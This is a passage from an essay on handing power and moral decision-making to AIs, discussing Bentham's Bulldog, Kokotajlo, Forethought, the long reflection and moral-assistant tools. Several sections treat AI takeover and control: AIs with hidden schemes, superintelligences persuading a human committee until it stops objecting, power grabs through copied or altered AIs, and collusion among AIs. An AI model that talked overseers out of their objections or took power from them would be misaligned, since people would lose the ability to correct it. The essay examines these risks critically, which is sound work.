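Bentham's Bulldog compares three ways the future could go. In an optimal world, someone has organised everything according to the right values. In a compromise world, everything is organised according to a bargain among reasonable moral views. An unguided world is more like the present one, where nobody directs things according to any particular moral view. He guesses that a compromise world would have less than 10% of the value of an optimal one, and an unguided world less than 10% of the value of a compromise one, and so less than 1% of the value of an optimal one. He thinks a well-run handoff to AIs would probably lead to the optimal world if there are moral facts and to the compromise world if there are none, while human control would probably lead to the unguided one.

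Population ethics, the study of how many people there should be and how well off, shows why he thinks so much depends on getting the answers right. Totalism adds up everyone's welfare. Critical-level theories count an extra life as good only if its welfare is above some threshold, called the critical level. In an invented example, the same resources could support either 100 billion people whose lives are barely worth living, with a welfare of 1 each, or 100 million people with a welfare of 10 each, and the critical level is 5.

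| | 100 billion people at welfare 1 | 100 million people at welfare 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Totalism | +100 billion | +1 billion |
| Critical level of 5 | −400 billion | +0.5 billion |

If totalism is right, a world that follows the critical-level theory gets only 1% of the value it could have had. But the world a totalist would most want is a catastrophe if the critical-level theory is right. Philosophers who have spent careers on the question still disagree about which theory is right.

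The two 10% figures are personal guesses and weren't calculated. They also depend on the idea that value keeps growing as people use more of the universe. Someone who thinks that most of what matters is a good life for everyone on Earth might put the unguided world at 80% of the best one. The *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* points out that even a future worth a tiny fraction of the best possible one could be far better than the present, with joy and freedom in it.

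How much risk a handoff is worth depends heavily on the choice of scale. Let the optimal world score 100 and an empty universe 0. If the unguided world scores less than 1, a 2% chance of the optimal world and a 98% chance of an empty universe is a better bet than leaving people in charge. If it scores 80, the chance of success would have to be above 80%. Bentham's Bulldog wants people to be sure they have solved alignment first, and doesn't recommend such a gamble. But he makes an exception when the alternative is worse, and anyone who took his figures literally would find such cases everywhere.

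### A parliament of moral theories

If there are no moral facts, reflective AIs would have no right answer to find. Bentham's Bulldog would then have them act as if a parliament of moral theories were in charge, with each theory's share of seats matching the share of people who would hold it after ideal reflection. In his example, totalism would get 50 of 100 seats, a person-affecting view, on which there is no moral reason to create extra happy people, would get 30, and a critical-level theory would get 20.

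The essay assigns seats in the parliament but doesn't specify a voting rule, and a lot depends on the rule. Under simple majority voting, the totalists in his example are one seat short of being able to win every vote, which would leave the other theories with no influence. Bargaining would protect minorities better. For instance, the totalists could promise that every new person will live well above the critical level, and get support for a large population in return. Bentham's Bulldog imagines something like this, with huge numbers of digital minds whose lives go well on every theory of well-being, but he admits he doesn't know how good such a bargain would be by each theory's standards. Bargaining also has dangers, as Cederborg's example of the people who threatened to create a hell shows.

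The seats also depend on what people would conclude after reflecting, and the woman who eats meat might not always reach the same conclusion. If she would reject meat in 70% of the reasonable ways her reflection could go, the parliament could give 0.7 of her vote to the side against eating meat and 0.3 to the other side. Her doubt would then still influence decisions, whereas it would not if the AI picked one of those outcomes and gave that side her whole vote.

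Anthropic has already published similar hopes in the guiding document for its Claude models, in a passage that Bentham's Bulldog approves of. Anthropic hopes that Claude will follow a true universal ethics if one exists. If none does, Claude should follow whatever consensus would emerge if humanity's moral traditions grew in ways that people endorse. If there is no such consensus either, Claude should follow the ideals in the document itself, as people committed to them would refine them.

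### Six conditions for a handoff

Bentham's Bulldog would not hand off to today's systems. He sets six conditions:

- **Alignment.** People need strong evidence that the AIs have no hidden schemes, either from good behaviour when they had a real chance to misbehave or from tools that reveal their motives.
- **Philosophical aptitude.** The AIs should care about finding moral truths, change their minds in response to evidence, and sometimes hold moral views that no human holds.
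- **No lock-in.** They should remain willing to change their values, unless they have some strong reason to think they have found the right ones.
- **Coherence.** Their preferences should be stable and change only for good reasons, which he thinks is not true of current models.
- **Intelligence.** They should be clever enough for the decisions they take over, and vastly cleverer than people before they take over most of them.
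- **Testing.** They should first do well at lower-stakes work, such as running a company, and then spend a period advising the people who make the big decisions.

Even a gradual handoff would include definite steps, such as giving AIs control of the legal system, and he thinks people could check the conditions at those points.

An AI that was wrongly certain of its values could misapply the exception to the lock-in condition, because it would think it had a strong reason to make those values permanent. The condition therefore protects people only if the AI is also well calibrated.

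A reader who commented on the essay at Forethought asks why an AI aligned with human values would endorse a morality that contradicts them. Bentham's Bulldog wants AI to be aligned with whatever is right, so for him there is no contradiction. But this kind of alignment is harder to check, because an AI that recommends something that horrifies people may have found a moral truth or may be misaligned, and its behaviour could look the same in both cases.

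### Can people examine a better philosopher?

One proposal is to ask professional philosophers whether AIs are better at philosophy than the best humans. The philosophers don't have to agree about ethics to judge this. A utilitarian can see that a Kantian has written an excellent paper, and most people can recognise better philosophy than they could write. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog develops this into what he calls an escalating ladder. Human philosophers grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, without marking them down for unpopular conclusions, and developers use the grades to make AIs slightly better than the philosophers. Those AIs then grade the next generation, and so on.

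Each generation of AIs has to recognise real improvement in the next one. If each succeeds 95% of the time and no later generation repairs an earlier mistake, the chance that twenty steps all succeed is 0.95^20, or about 36%. Fin Moorhouse, the interviewer in a Forethought podcast episode, is also sceptical that AIs can evaluate each other as well as the plan requires.

A bigger problem is that skill at philosophy may not settle the questions that matter most. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that the ideal Kantian might be neither better nor worse at philosophy than the ideal utilitarian. If so, the ladder could produce a totalist and a critical-level theorist who are equally skilled, and the graders would have no grounds for choosing between them. He would trust the AIs where they agree, which is sensible, but he thinks most of the value of the future depends on questions such as population ethics,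 where they might not. He also gives only about 60% odds that AIs could answer such questions even in principle.

Running a company wouldn't test this ability either. Bad business decisions lose money, so the owners find out, but an AI with the wrong view of population ethics could govern for a thousand years without causing anything that people would recognise as evidence against that view.

People also couldn't easily check whether they need the parliament at all. Once the AIs had shown that they were good philosophers, Bentham's Bulldog would ask them whether there are moral facts. But good philosophers disagree about that too, and if Dai is right, developers may have trained their AIs towards whichever answer makes them most obedient.

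One doubt is that an AI that has never felt pain might not understand why pain is bad, however well it argues. Bentham's Bulldog replies that AIs learn human intuitions from human writing, and that people could build conscious AIs to do the reflecting if consciousness turned out to be necessary. Joe Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* argues that AIs should do philosophy in ways that people would endorse. This would make the AIs' reasoning easier to follow, but it might exclude some of the strange discoveries that Bentham's Bulldog hopes for.

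He argues that handing decisions to AIs can be worthwhile even if they haven't solved ethics, because sensible and well-motivated AIs would still make fewer terrible mistakes than people. This is more plausible than the hope of an optimal world, and people could test more of it in advance. But it is a much weaker reason to give up control, since people could get some of the same benefit by taking advice from AIs.

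### Who would lose their vote?

People who oppose even a benevolent dictator may oppose rule by benevolent AIs for the same reason. Bentham's Bulldog replies that if digital minds come to outnumber people, refusing them political rights would disenfranchise far more beings than a handoff would. Giving them votes would itself be a handoff, because they would win every election. He cites an estimate from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* that digital minds could outnumber humans a quadrillion to one. He doesn't take the number literally, but he thinks a handoff could help billions of beings for each person who lost a say.

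He also suspects that voting is valuable mainly because it leads to good decisions. Countries don't let children vote, and nobody thinks that people who know nothing about cancer should help choose which treatments to develop. Someone who values self-government for its own sake will reject this argument, since it assumes that results are what matter. Representative democracy, which he calls a kind of handoff, isn't a close parallel to handing moral decisions to AIs, because voters can remove their representatives at the next election.

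Votes for digital minds would be especially easy to abuse. A company that could copy a loyal AI a million times would have a million new voters. Readers at Forethought challenged him on this. One argued that states and companies can rewrite an AI's whole mind, so anyone who took control of the ruling AIs would control every institution at once. He answered that AIs influenced by such groups presumably wouldn't be virtuous, and that he supports handing power only to virtuous ones. The reader replied that a company could build a truly virtuous AI, wait for the world to hand over power, and then change it.

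To prevent power grabs, the essay proposes an international project to build the ruling AIs, or strict rules about who may build powerful ones. Governments could also require leading AIs from several developers to agree on a plan before it goes ahead, and have outside investigators check for collusion. These measures would make a power grab harder, but agreement would mean less if the developers had trained their AIs on mostly the same text. The AIs would also need protection from their developers for as long as they governed.

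### Strange conclusions and a division of space

Even if reflective AIs found the moral truth, people might not want to act on it. An environmentalist may care about forests and have no interest in promoting whatever turns out to be best. Bentham's Bulldog replies that people have reason to do what they would want if they knew more. Someone about to drink from a poisoned glass has a reason to put it down, even if she doesn't know about the poison.

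The comparison is weaker than it seems. Learning about the poison doesn't change the drinker's aim of staying alive, whereas moral reflection might change what the environmentalist cares about, as the novel that turns altruists into egoists would. She should perhaps accept the change if there are moral facts about what is worth caring about, but if there are none, she can reasonably ask why she should give up her present love of forests.

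She might also fear that reflection will make her values neater than she wants them to be, and lead her to conclusions she hates for the sake of consistency. Bentham's Bulldog replies that if reason requires consistency, she should welcome it, and if it doesn't, good philosophers will realise this, and so will the AIs. The second half of his reply assumes that the AIs' reasoning controls their habits. But developers who had trained them to have stable, coherent preferences, as he recommends, might also have made them favour tidy theories.

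His most practical answer is a deal in which people would keep the solar system and a large share of other resources, and run them by present human values, while reflective AIs would decide what to do with the rest of the universe. Most people care mainly about what happens near Earth, and distant stars would take a very long time to reach, so both sides could get most of what they want. The Milky Way has more than 100 billion stars. If people kept a thousand of them, the AIs would get more than 99.99999% of the galaxy.

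The deal works best when neither side minds what the other does. A critical-level theorist would mind very much if the AIs created 100 billion people with lives barely worth living, even if they lived far away. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that such a result would horrify many people. The deal also would not help animals on Earth if present human values keep them on factory farms. He concedes that the deal would allow serious moral errors nearby, but thinks this is worth it if good values govern nearly everything else.

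### Handing power back

Handing moral decisions to reflective AIs could still lock in whatever those AIs happened to value. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that people can keep power for a while and hand it over later. But he doesn't think this is obviously less risky than giving AIs power that might later return to people, since people have sometimes locked in harmful institutions for very long periods. If a handoff comes early, he wants a legal process, something like a constitutional convention, for people to take power back. In their discussion for Forethought, he and Moorhouse also consider the opposite idea, that people should bind themselves so they can't change course later, as Odysseus did when he had himself tied to the mast so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens.

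However, people who have kept power can hand it to a superintelligence whenever they choose, while people who have handed it over can recover it only if the superintelligence respects the law that lets them. The convention therefore depends on the AIs' good character, and would be least reliable if people had misjudged it.

*Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* lists reasons the AIs might also return power without being asked. They could decide that the handoff had been a mistake, or finish a limited task and leave the next stage to people. They might find that they couldn't go further without becoming more capable, and that they couldn't make themselves trustworthy at that level. Misaligned AIs might be honest enough on this one point to admit they are misaligned and step down. The essay concludes that a return of power is likely enough that people shouldn't dismantle their own institutions.

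It describes a much more modest handoff than Bentham's Bulldog does. Its AIs would deal with immediate dangers, stop coups and protect people from extreme persuasion, while decisions about space were left for later. They would ask people about their values and help them reflect in ordinary ways, such as reading essays and talking to each other. In one imagined case, an AI offers to record a man's choice at once but thinks he would want to read a certain essay first. It tells him how much AI thinking about human minds influenced the essay, and that it picked the essay from a fixed menu of 10 million. The choice of essay can therefore carry at most about 23 bits of influence over him (log2 of 10 million). An adviser that wrote a new essay for him could influence him far more. An inspector could check this limit, but it doesn't guarantee honest help, since one well-chosen essay might be enough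 to change his mind.

Keeping the institutions may not be enough. One reader of the essay warns that parliaments and ministries could survive on paper while the people in them forgot how to govern. Reviewing an AI's proposals doesn't teach anyone to come up with proposals, or to make a decision under pressure and carry it out. Officials might go on writing sensible reviews long after they had lost these skills, and if the handoff went well, they would have no occasion to notice. To be able to take power back, people would have to keep practising even when practice looked like a waste of money.

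### Doubts that no longer change anything

After a handoff to AIs, people could keep all their moral doubts, but those doubts might no longer affect what is decided. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Types of Handoff to AIs* (2026) distinguishes handing off trust, where AIs could betray people if they chose to, from handing off decisions, where AIs make the decisions in practice even if a human formally approves them. He compares the second to a child king who has legal authority but leaves everything to his vizier, so anyone who wants to know whether the kingdom will go to war should study the vizier.

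Kokotajlo also describes a scene from *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast, in which a human committee has formal authority over an army of superintelligences. Whenever the committee objected, the AIs patiently explained why the objection was wrong, and the members changed their minds. Eventually they stopped objecting. Their record of withdrawn objections would look the same whether the AIs had been right every time or only very persuasive.

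The effect on the woman's 49% credence that eating animals is gravely wrong is easy to calculate. When she chose her own meals, that doubt gave eating meat an expected score of about −48.5, which was enough to protect the animals. Suppose that an AI now sets farming policy, and that its credence is 0.5%. It gets

0.995 × 1 + 0.005 × (−100) ≈ +0.5,

so the farms stay open. She may be as doubtful as ever and refuse meat at her own table, but the AI's credence decides what happens to the animals. If the AI is better informed than she is, that may be an improvement. If its developers trained it to be overconfident, her doubt can no longer correct the mistake.

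AIs can begin to shape moral decisions before anyone hands those decisions over. A reader of Kokotajlo's essay suggests the term "epistemic handoff" for a president who makes every choice himself but relies on an AI for all his briefings. His doubts would still affect his decisions, but the AI would largely determine which doubts he had.

A government could give people's doubts some influence without letting people overrule the AIs. For example, the law could delay an irreversible decision for a year if a committee still objected to it after hearing the AI's explanation. The members then wouldn't have to win an argument against a superintelligence to have an effect. The delay would be harmful in an emergency, and speed is one of the main reasons Bentham's Bulldog gives for handing decisions to AIs. It would do much less harm for decisions about distant galaxies, which nobody could reach for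 a very long time.

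## Why should people go on deliberating about morality themselves?

A committee that can delay an AI's decision for a year adds little unless its members have done some moral thinking of their own, instead of getting all their views from the AI. But if morally reflective AIs would reason better than people, as Bentham's Bulldog expects, it isn't obvious why people should deliberate themselves. Defenders of human deliberation say that open disagreement exposes mistakes, that people should understand why their actions are right, that moral abilities weaken without use, and that nobody else can decide what kind of person someone becomes. Some of these reasons matter much more for private choices than for public ones.

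### Disagreement and mistakes

John Stuart Mill gave the classic defence of open disagreement in *On Liberty* (1859). If a society silences an opinion that is true or partly true, it loses a chance to correct itself. Even if the accepted opinion is entirely true, Mill thought that people who never heard it challenged would hold it as a prejudice and gradually forget what it meant. He didn't think wisdom protected a ruler from error, and his example was Marcus Aurelius, who was among the most thoughtful of the Roman emperors and still persecuted the Christians. Mill also wanted people to hear objections from those who actually believe them. An AI could write the woman a fine defence of livestock farming, but a farmer might raise something that neither she nor the AI had considered.

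Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* (2026) asks how diverse the group holding power should be once AI has transformed society. A lone dictator would probably surround himself with people and AIs that depended on him and agreed with him, whereas equals with different values could challenge each other. Forethought guesses that most of this benefit comes from increasing the number of powerful people from one to somewhere between ten and a hundred. Rob Wiblin, interviewing MacAskill in February 2026, noted that people who gain influence in an organisation stop getting the pushback that sharpens their ideas.

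A larger group is also more likely to include someone with a rare insight. Suppose that one person in 1,000 has noticed something morally important that everyone else has missed. The chance that a randomly chosen group of n people includes at least one such person is

1 − 0.999^n,

which is about 1% for 10 people, 63% for 1,000 and 99.995% for 10,000. After that, adding people makes almost no difference. Forethought also thinks this benefit runs out at around 10,000 people, but for another reason. By then the group would probably include someone who told their AIs to make the best case for every known value system and invent millions of new ones, so nobody would need a human champion for each. *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (2026) reports a related argument by the philosophers Olivia Bailey and Thi Nguyen, who think that society gains when some people explore unusual moral visions, because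 a few of these, like those of the first abolitionists, turn out to be real advances.

Variety is also risky, because the more people hold power, the more likely it is that one of them will want to destroy something everyone else values and be able to do it. Weighing these effects, Forethought estimates that the best number of powerful people is between 10,000 and a million, if they differ from each other as much as randomly chosen people do. Forethought acknowledges that its figures depend heavily on guesses and that the best number is probably higher.

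None of this requires human disagreement, since AIs with different values could argue with each other. Human deliberation adds something only if people notice mistakes that the AIs share. In an invented example, an AI reaches 1,000 moral conclusions and gets 50 of them wrong. People who have thought for themselves object to 40% of the wrong conclusions and 10% of the right ones, which makes 20 good objections and 95 bad ones. If they could overrule the AI whenever they objected, mistakes would rise from 50 to 125. But if each objection only made the AI and its critics reconsider the conclusion, they might correct up to 20 mistakes. People who had learned all their morality from the AI might object to just one or two of the 50 wrong conclusions. So human objections can be worth considering even when most of them are wrong, provided that people formed them independently.

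### Being told and understanding

In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), the philosopher Alison Hills describes Eleanor, who has always enjoyed meat and realises that eating it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, Eleanor asks a reliable friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. Hills accepts that people can gain moral knowledge this way, but Eleanor doesn't understand why eating meat is wrong. For Hills, understanding involves abilities such as following an explanation, putting it in one's own words, and drawing the right conclusion from the reasons in a similar case.

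The difference would show if someone offered Eleanor oysters, because she can't tell whether her friend's verdict about meat extends to them. If she knew the reason was that animals suffer, she could ask whether oysters suffer. Hills also thinks that a fully admirable action is one done for the reasons that make it right. Eleanor gives up meat because her friend said eating it is wrong, but her friend's saying so isn't what makes it wrong.

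A superintelligence could give reasons for its verdicts, and Eleanor could come to understand them as students come to understand a proof. Hills's argument is therefore a much stronger objection to taking an AI's word than to learning from it. Deferring can also be the more responsible choice. A manager who is in love with a job applicant should probably let a colleague decide who deserves the job, even if he can't see where his own judgement has gone wrong.

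Eleanor's decision about eating meat also affects animals. Suppose she would reach the right answer 70% of the time on her own, and her adviser would reach it 95% of the time. If she relies only on her own judgement, she will make six times as many mistakes as her adviser, and others will suffer for them. She could instead follow the advice while she tries to work out why it is right. She would not yet deserve full credit for giving up meat, but that seems a minor loss.

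In *AI as IA*, a survey of the ethics of using AI to improve human thinking, Erler and Müller (2025) also think morality differs from other subjects in this respect. They imagine Theodore, who leaves his retirement savings to a trusted adviser because he doesn't want to learn about investing. Nobody should criticise him for this. But someone who always deferred to a device about weighty moral choices, and could only repeat its rationale when asked to justify them, would arguably have failed to develop an important part of themselves.

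Theodore could reply that the device is part of his mind. On the philosopher Andy Clark's theory of the extended mind, an external tool can count as part of someone's thinking if it is reliably available and easy to use, and if the person accepts its output more or less automatically. On this theory, when the device reasons about ethics, so does Theodore. Erler and Müller point out that the theory is controversial. Even if it is true, it would be bad for Theodore to accept moral advice as automatically as the theory requires, because the more he did so, the less likely he would be to notice a mistake.

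### Would people lose the ability?

People who hand their moral reasoning to AI might become worse at it through lack of practice. Erler and Müller respond to this fear with arguments rather than measurements. They say that many devices would leave the reasoning to the user. For example, one might warn her that she is too tired to judge fairly, and another might track her progress towards her charitable goals. Even when a device recommends an action, she can examine its justification before she decides.

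A person can check the adviser's recommendations, but she may not keep doing so. Suppose that checking a recommendation takes an hour and that the adviser is wrong once in every 200 recommendations. She would have to spend about 200 hours to find one mistake, even if her checking never failed. Most people would stop long before that, and they would stop sooner if the adviser were better. Whether this would weaken their moral judgement is an empirical question. People who use calculators get worse at long division without much harm, but moral judgement is harder to do without, because people also need it when they talk to their children or decide whether to trust the adviser.

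*Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) describes another way moral AI could leave a society with less goodwill. In the paper's mathematical model, the mix of people changes, but no individual loses any skill or motivation.

In Ao and Wu's illustration, strangers are paired up and each chooses whether to cooperate or defect. Both get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets 0 and the defector gets 5. Selfish people care only about these payoffs, so they defect whenever they can. Conditional cooperators also value mutual cooperation for its own sake, which makes it worth 6 to them, so they are willing to cooperate if they think the other person is at least 50% likely to. Nobody can see which type a stranger is. If fewer than half the population are conditional cooperators, everyone defects and gets 1.

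Now suppose that people can act through a "moral AI" that is able only to cooperate, and that strangers can see who is using one. A conditional cooperator who meets a moral AI cooperates with it, while a selfish person exploits it. If 40% of people are conditional cooperators, the model implies that 70% of them will use the moral AI. Their average payoff, including those who don't use it, is

0.7 × 1.2 + 0.3 × 1.56 ≈ 1.31,

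while selfish people get 0.28 × 5 + 0.72 × 1 = 2.12, because 28% of the strangers they meet are using a moral AI. Both types do better than before, but the selfish gain far more.

Ao and Wu assume that types with higher payoffs become more common over time. Conditional cooperators therefore fall from 40% of the population towards a sixth, and as they do, fewer of them find the moral AI worth the risk. Eventually nobody uses it and everyone defects again, but far fewer people would like to cooperate than at the start.

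The result depends on strangers having to deal with whomever they meet. In one variant, people can look at the other side's AI and walk away. In one equilibrium of this variant, everyone, including the selfish, uses the moral AI and refuses to deal with anyone who doesn't. Everyone then gets a payoff of 3, and conditional cooperators stop declining. But in other equilibria the selfish still do better, so being able to refuse doesn't guarantee the good result.

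The model gives a reason to protect people who commit themselves to behaving well, though Ao and Wu do not test it on real populations. It does not support the claim that the woman's own judgement would weaken if she consulted an adviser, because Ao and Wu's moral AI restricts what its user can do and gives her no advice.

### What a person has to go through herself

In *How long is the long reflection?*, an essay for Forethought, Torges (2026) distinguishes two things people mean by moral reflection. One is learning, which means forming more accurate beliefs about facts. AI could speed this up enormously, and Torges expects people to defer to AI about facts once it has repeatedly proved right. The other is becoming, which means changing what one values and how one decides. He agrees with Carlsmith that this partly requires people to choose.

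Suppose an AI simulates many possible futures of a man who wants revenge, and reports that he would stop wanting it if he became a more whole person. The man now knows something about himself, but he still wants revenge. Torges thinks that only going through the experiences that lead to the change could change him, not being told the result. This would be a problem even if there were moral facts, because someone can learn that revenge is wrong and not care enough to give it up. Learning would be enough only if grasping a moral fact were overwhelmingly motivating in itself.

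The man might ask the AI to skip the simulations and just tell him what he will choose, but Torges argues that this wouldn't help either. For example, the woman asks, "Will I give up meat?" She will hear the answer before she acts, so the AI has to allow for her reaction to it. She could react in only four ways.

| What she does if told she will stop | What she does if told she will carry on | Predictions that come true |
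|---|---|---|
| Stops | Stops | Only "you will stop" |
| Carries on | Carries on | Only "you will carry on" |
| Carries on | Stops | Neither |
| Stops | Carries on | Both |

If only one prediction can come true, she may have been going to make that choice anyway, so the prediction hasn't helped her choose. Or hearing a prediction may have caused her choice, so it has influenced her without her reflecting at all. If she would defy any prediction she heard, the AI can't truthfully tell her what she will choose. If she would go along with any prediction, either one would come true, and the AI makes her choice by picking one. She could tell it how to pick, but then she would be deciding for herself again.

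This argument works against unconditional predictions, but people can get around it by asking for conditional ones. If an AI tells a recovering gambler that he will be back at the casino within a month unless he gives his bank card to his sister, he can give her the card. An unconditional prediction can be useful too. If the woman learns that she would give up meat in three years whatever she heard, she could ask herself why she is waiting. Torges could fairly answer that she would be acting on the values of someone she has not yet become, but doing so would still spare the animals she would otherwise have eaten in those three years.

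Torges thinks an AI can help shape who people become only as a mentor, coach, friend or artist does, by encouraging, inspiring, teaching and warning. People would have to judge whether its influence was good for them by its methods and the quality of the relationship, not by the outcome. He also doubts that people should hand the future to the selves they would become after thousands of years of reflection. Those selves might be wiser but would also be very strange, and people alive now would have to live in the world those selves designed.

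This argument would hold however good AI became at ethics. It is also the narrowest argument, because it gives the woman a strong claim to decide what she will come to care about but no claim to decide what happens to pigs while she deliberates.

### From 10,000 years to a few months

Torges's title refers to the long reflection, a period in which humanity would work out its values in safety before taking irreversible steps. In one 2018 podcast, MacAskill suggested that 10 billion people might debate for 10,000 years, and in another he suggested perhaps a million years. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Long reflection* collects other early estimates: centuries or more from Toby Ord, perhaps tens of thousands of years from a research agenda by Hilary Greaves and colleagues, and thousands or millions of years from Wei Dai.

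MacAskill has since turned to a broader idea, "viatopia", a society on track for an excellent future without yet knowing what that future is. Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* treats the long reflection as one possible form of viatopia, and adds that with superintelligence it might not take long in calendar time. According to Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, the reflection may take thousands of years if the people in charge want to go through the whole process themselves, but they might finish within months if they defer to AI advisers.

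The arithmetic behind the shorter estimate is reasonable. Ten billion people debating for 10,000 years would do 10^14 person-years of thinking. A trillion AIs, each thinking 200 times as fast as a person, could do the same amount in six months. They might produce every argument and piece of evidence that the people would have. But if someone could learn what matters to them only by spending twenty years raising children and living with their mistakes, the AIs' speed would not shorten that time.

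Torges therefore thinks estimates of how long reflection would take shrank because people assumed AI would speed up becoming as much as learning. Reflection could be over in months only if people handed almost all of it to AIs. He thinks people have to choose how long it lasts, and he leaves open how long that should be.

### What could go wrong with a long pause?

A society that stopped expanding and competing might also stop thinking well. A commenter on *decoupling deliberation from competition*, a post on the Alignment Forum, asks whether human deliberation has progressed this far only because of competition. The habits of argument that came from the European Enlightenment spread largely through conquest, or because people adopted them to avoid being conquered. Firms lose money when they misunderstand their customers, and armies that misunderstand the enemy lose battles. If nothing depended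 on being right, ideas might spread because they were fun to believe or showed loyalty to a group.

But a pause on irreversible steps doesn't have to stop trade, science or experiments in how to live. Competition is also a poor test of moral ideas in particular, since countries that kept slaves often won their wars. The objection is more troubling if it concerns motivation. Many people devote themselves to a moral cause because something terrible is happening, and in a world where nothing seemed urgent, fewer might care enough to keep looking for moral mistakes.

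Critics also fear that a pause would make everyone alike. Some authority would need powers close to those of a world government to stop every country and company from settling space for centuries. People who grew up under it might come to see change itself as wrong. If ending the pause required almost everyone's agreement, a small group could keep it going forever.

Forethought suggests starting much smaller. The country that leads in AI could pause development for a month, and extend the pause if its reflection showed that it needed longer. It might be able to do this alone without losing its lead. Or it could convene representatives of every country for a month to write a constitution that would last only a year. People could then stop deliberating whenever they thought they had done enough.

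Short terms make it unlikely that people will get stuck in a pause they don't want, but they also make a very long one unlikely. If there is a 90% chance of renewal each month, the pause will last an average of

1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 months.

A pause renewed monthly would last an average of 10,000 years only if the chance of each renewal were more than 99.999%. If each term were instead twice as long as the one before, 17 terms would cover more than 10,000 years. But Forethought warns that leaders could use the same steps to make a short hold on power permanent. A pause with lengthening terms would be safe only if the people living under it had a real chance to refuse each renewal.

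Meanwhile, any wrongs that people had not yet recognised would continue. A long reflection of 10,000 years would last 125 lifetimes of 80 years each, even if, as its supporters think, that is almost nothing compared with the billions of years humanity may have ahead of it. People who suffered during the reflection would not live to enjoy what came after. Those who profit from a practice would also have good reason to prolong the debate, like the slave owner who kept saying he needed more time to study the question.

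The reply is that a pause on irreversible steps still allows reversible reforms. People could close livestock farms in the first year and reopen them in the fiftieth if they changed their minds. The woman's 49% credence was enough to justify giving up meat, and an equally doubtful society could reason the same way. Killing an animal, however, is about as irreversible as anything people do. A strict rule against irreversible steps would seem to protect farm animals until the debate was over, though few supporters of the long reflection seem to have had this in mind.

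The hardest objection to answer is that starting the pause would require decisions that people were supposed to make after reflecting. As EA Forum summarises it, almost eliminating the risk of human extinction and similar disasters would require large, irreversible decisions about settling space, governing the world and enhancing human minds. Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, gives the example of enhancement. MacAskill hoped that people with enormous amounts of time, and perhaps enhanced intellects, would converge on the correct moral view if there was one. But whether people should enhance themselves is one of the main things they would need to reflect on. By changing human nature to answer the question, they might already have ruled out the best future.

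Stocker's example shows that people can't neatly secure their safety first and think about values afterwards. Pausing is still worthwhile, because without it they would make the same irreversible decisions with less thought. They can also look for options that are easier to undo. A drug that sharpens someone's thinking for a week commits people to much less than a genetic change that their children would inherit. Some decisions will have no reversible option, and people will have to make those while still unsure.

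### Assistants that decide, apply or ask

People who want to do some of their own moral thinking can still get help from AI, but how much they do will depend on the kind of help. Philosophers call an AI built to give such help an artificial moral assistant. One kind gives verdicts, so if a user asks about eating a pork chop, it tells her not to. A second kind, which Julian Savulescu and Hannah Maslen proposed in 2015, works from the user's own principles. If she says she opposes needless suffering, it tells her which foods would cause the least. A third kind, which Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed in 2020, is modelled on Socrates. It might ask her why she would never hurt a dog but will pay someone to kill a pig.

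Galatolo and colleagues like the Socratic idea but complain that Lara and Deckers never say how the assistant should reason, so they propose a procedure. The assistant lists what the user could do and what would probably follow. It then takes an abstract value, such as loyalty or fairness, and works out a rule that fits the situation. Finally, it checks each option against the rule and shows its reasoning, so that the user can decide. In one of their cases, a terminally ill patient tells a doctor called Lucas that they want help to die. The assistant starts from the value of sanctity, derives the rule that Lucas should uphold the sanctity of life, and concludes that helping the patient would break it.

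Other values might lead to different rules for Lucas, and the procedure deliberately leaves him to weigh them. But much depends on how a value is turned into a rule. Someone could argue, for example, that respecting the sanctity of life includes respecting how a person wants their life to end.

Galatolo and colleagues built a test called AMAeval to see whether language models could derive a rule from a value and check an action against that rule. They gave it to 18 open models, which had to judge arguments that people had already graded and write arguments of their own. A version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 had the best overall score, 62.19, just ahead of a version of Google's Gemma 3 at 61.94. The models were worse at deriving rules than at checking actions. When they judged existing arguments, the best model matched the human grades 41.6% of the time for deriving rules and 70.7% for checking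 actions. That comparison exaggerates the difference, because the first task had five possible grades and the second only two. The gap remained when the models wrote their own arguments, with best scores of 80.4% and 98.1%.

Those last figures are somewhat uncertain because another language model did the marking, and it agreed with human graders only 75% of the time when the researchers tested it. The models they studied are also old by now, and none were trained to reason at length before answering. The researchers didn't test any users either, so we don't know whether people think better about moral questions after using such an assistant.

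An assistant that gives verdicts leaves the woman the least to deliberate about, though it may still be the right choice in an emergency or when her mistakes would harm other people. One that applies her principles leaves her to choose them, but it gives her no reason to doubt them and no practice in applying them. A Socratic assistant leaves her the most to deliberate about, but it is slow, and she may reach a worse answer than if she had asked for a verdict.

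The assistant's questions can influence the woman too. Teng and colleagues' chatbot mostly asked questions, and it still changed people's moral ratings. If an assistant always asks about the pig and never about the farmer, she will do all the reasoning herself and still reach the conclusion it was steering her toward. She could ask a second assistant, with different instructions, which questions the first one left out.

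In his conversation with Wiblin, MacAskill favours something between a tool that only obeys and an AI with a moral agenda of its own. He would give AIs some broad concern for others, so that they encourage users to reflect and to consider the people their actions affect, but he would not have them promote a particular moral view. He suggests that any idea they have of a good outcome should be very broad or uncontroversial. This would make them easier for people with different values to trust. But societies differ in what they find uncontroversial, and this has included slavery in some of them.
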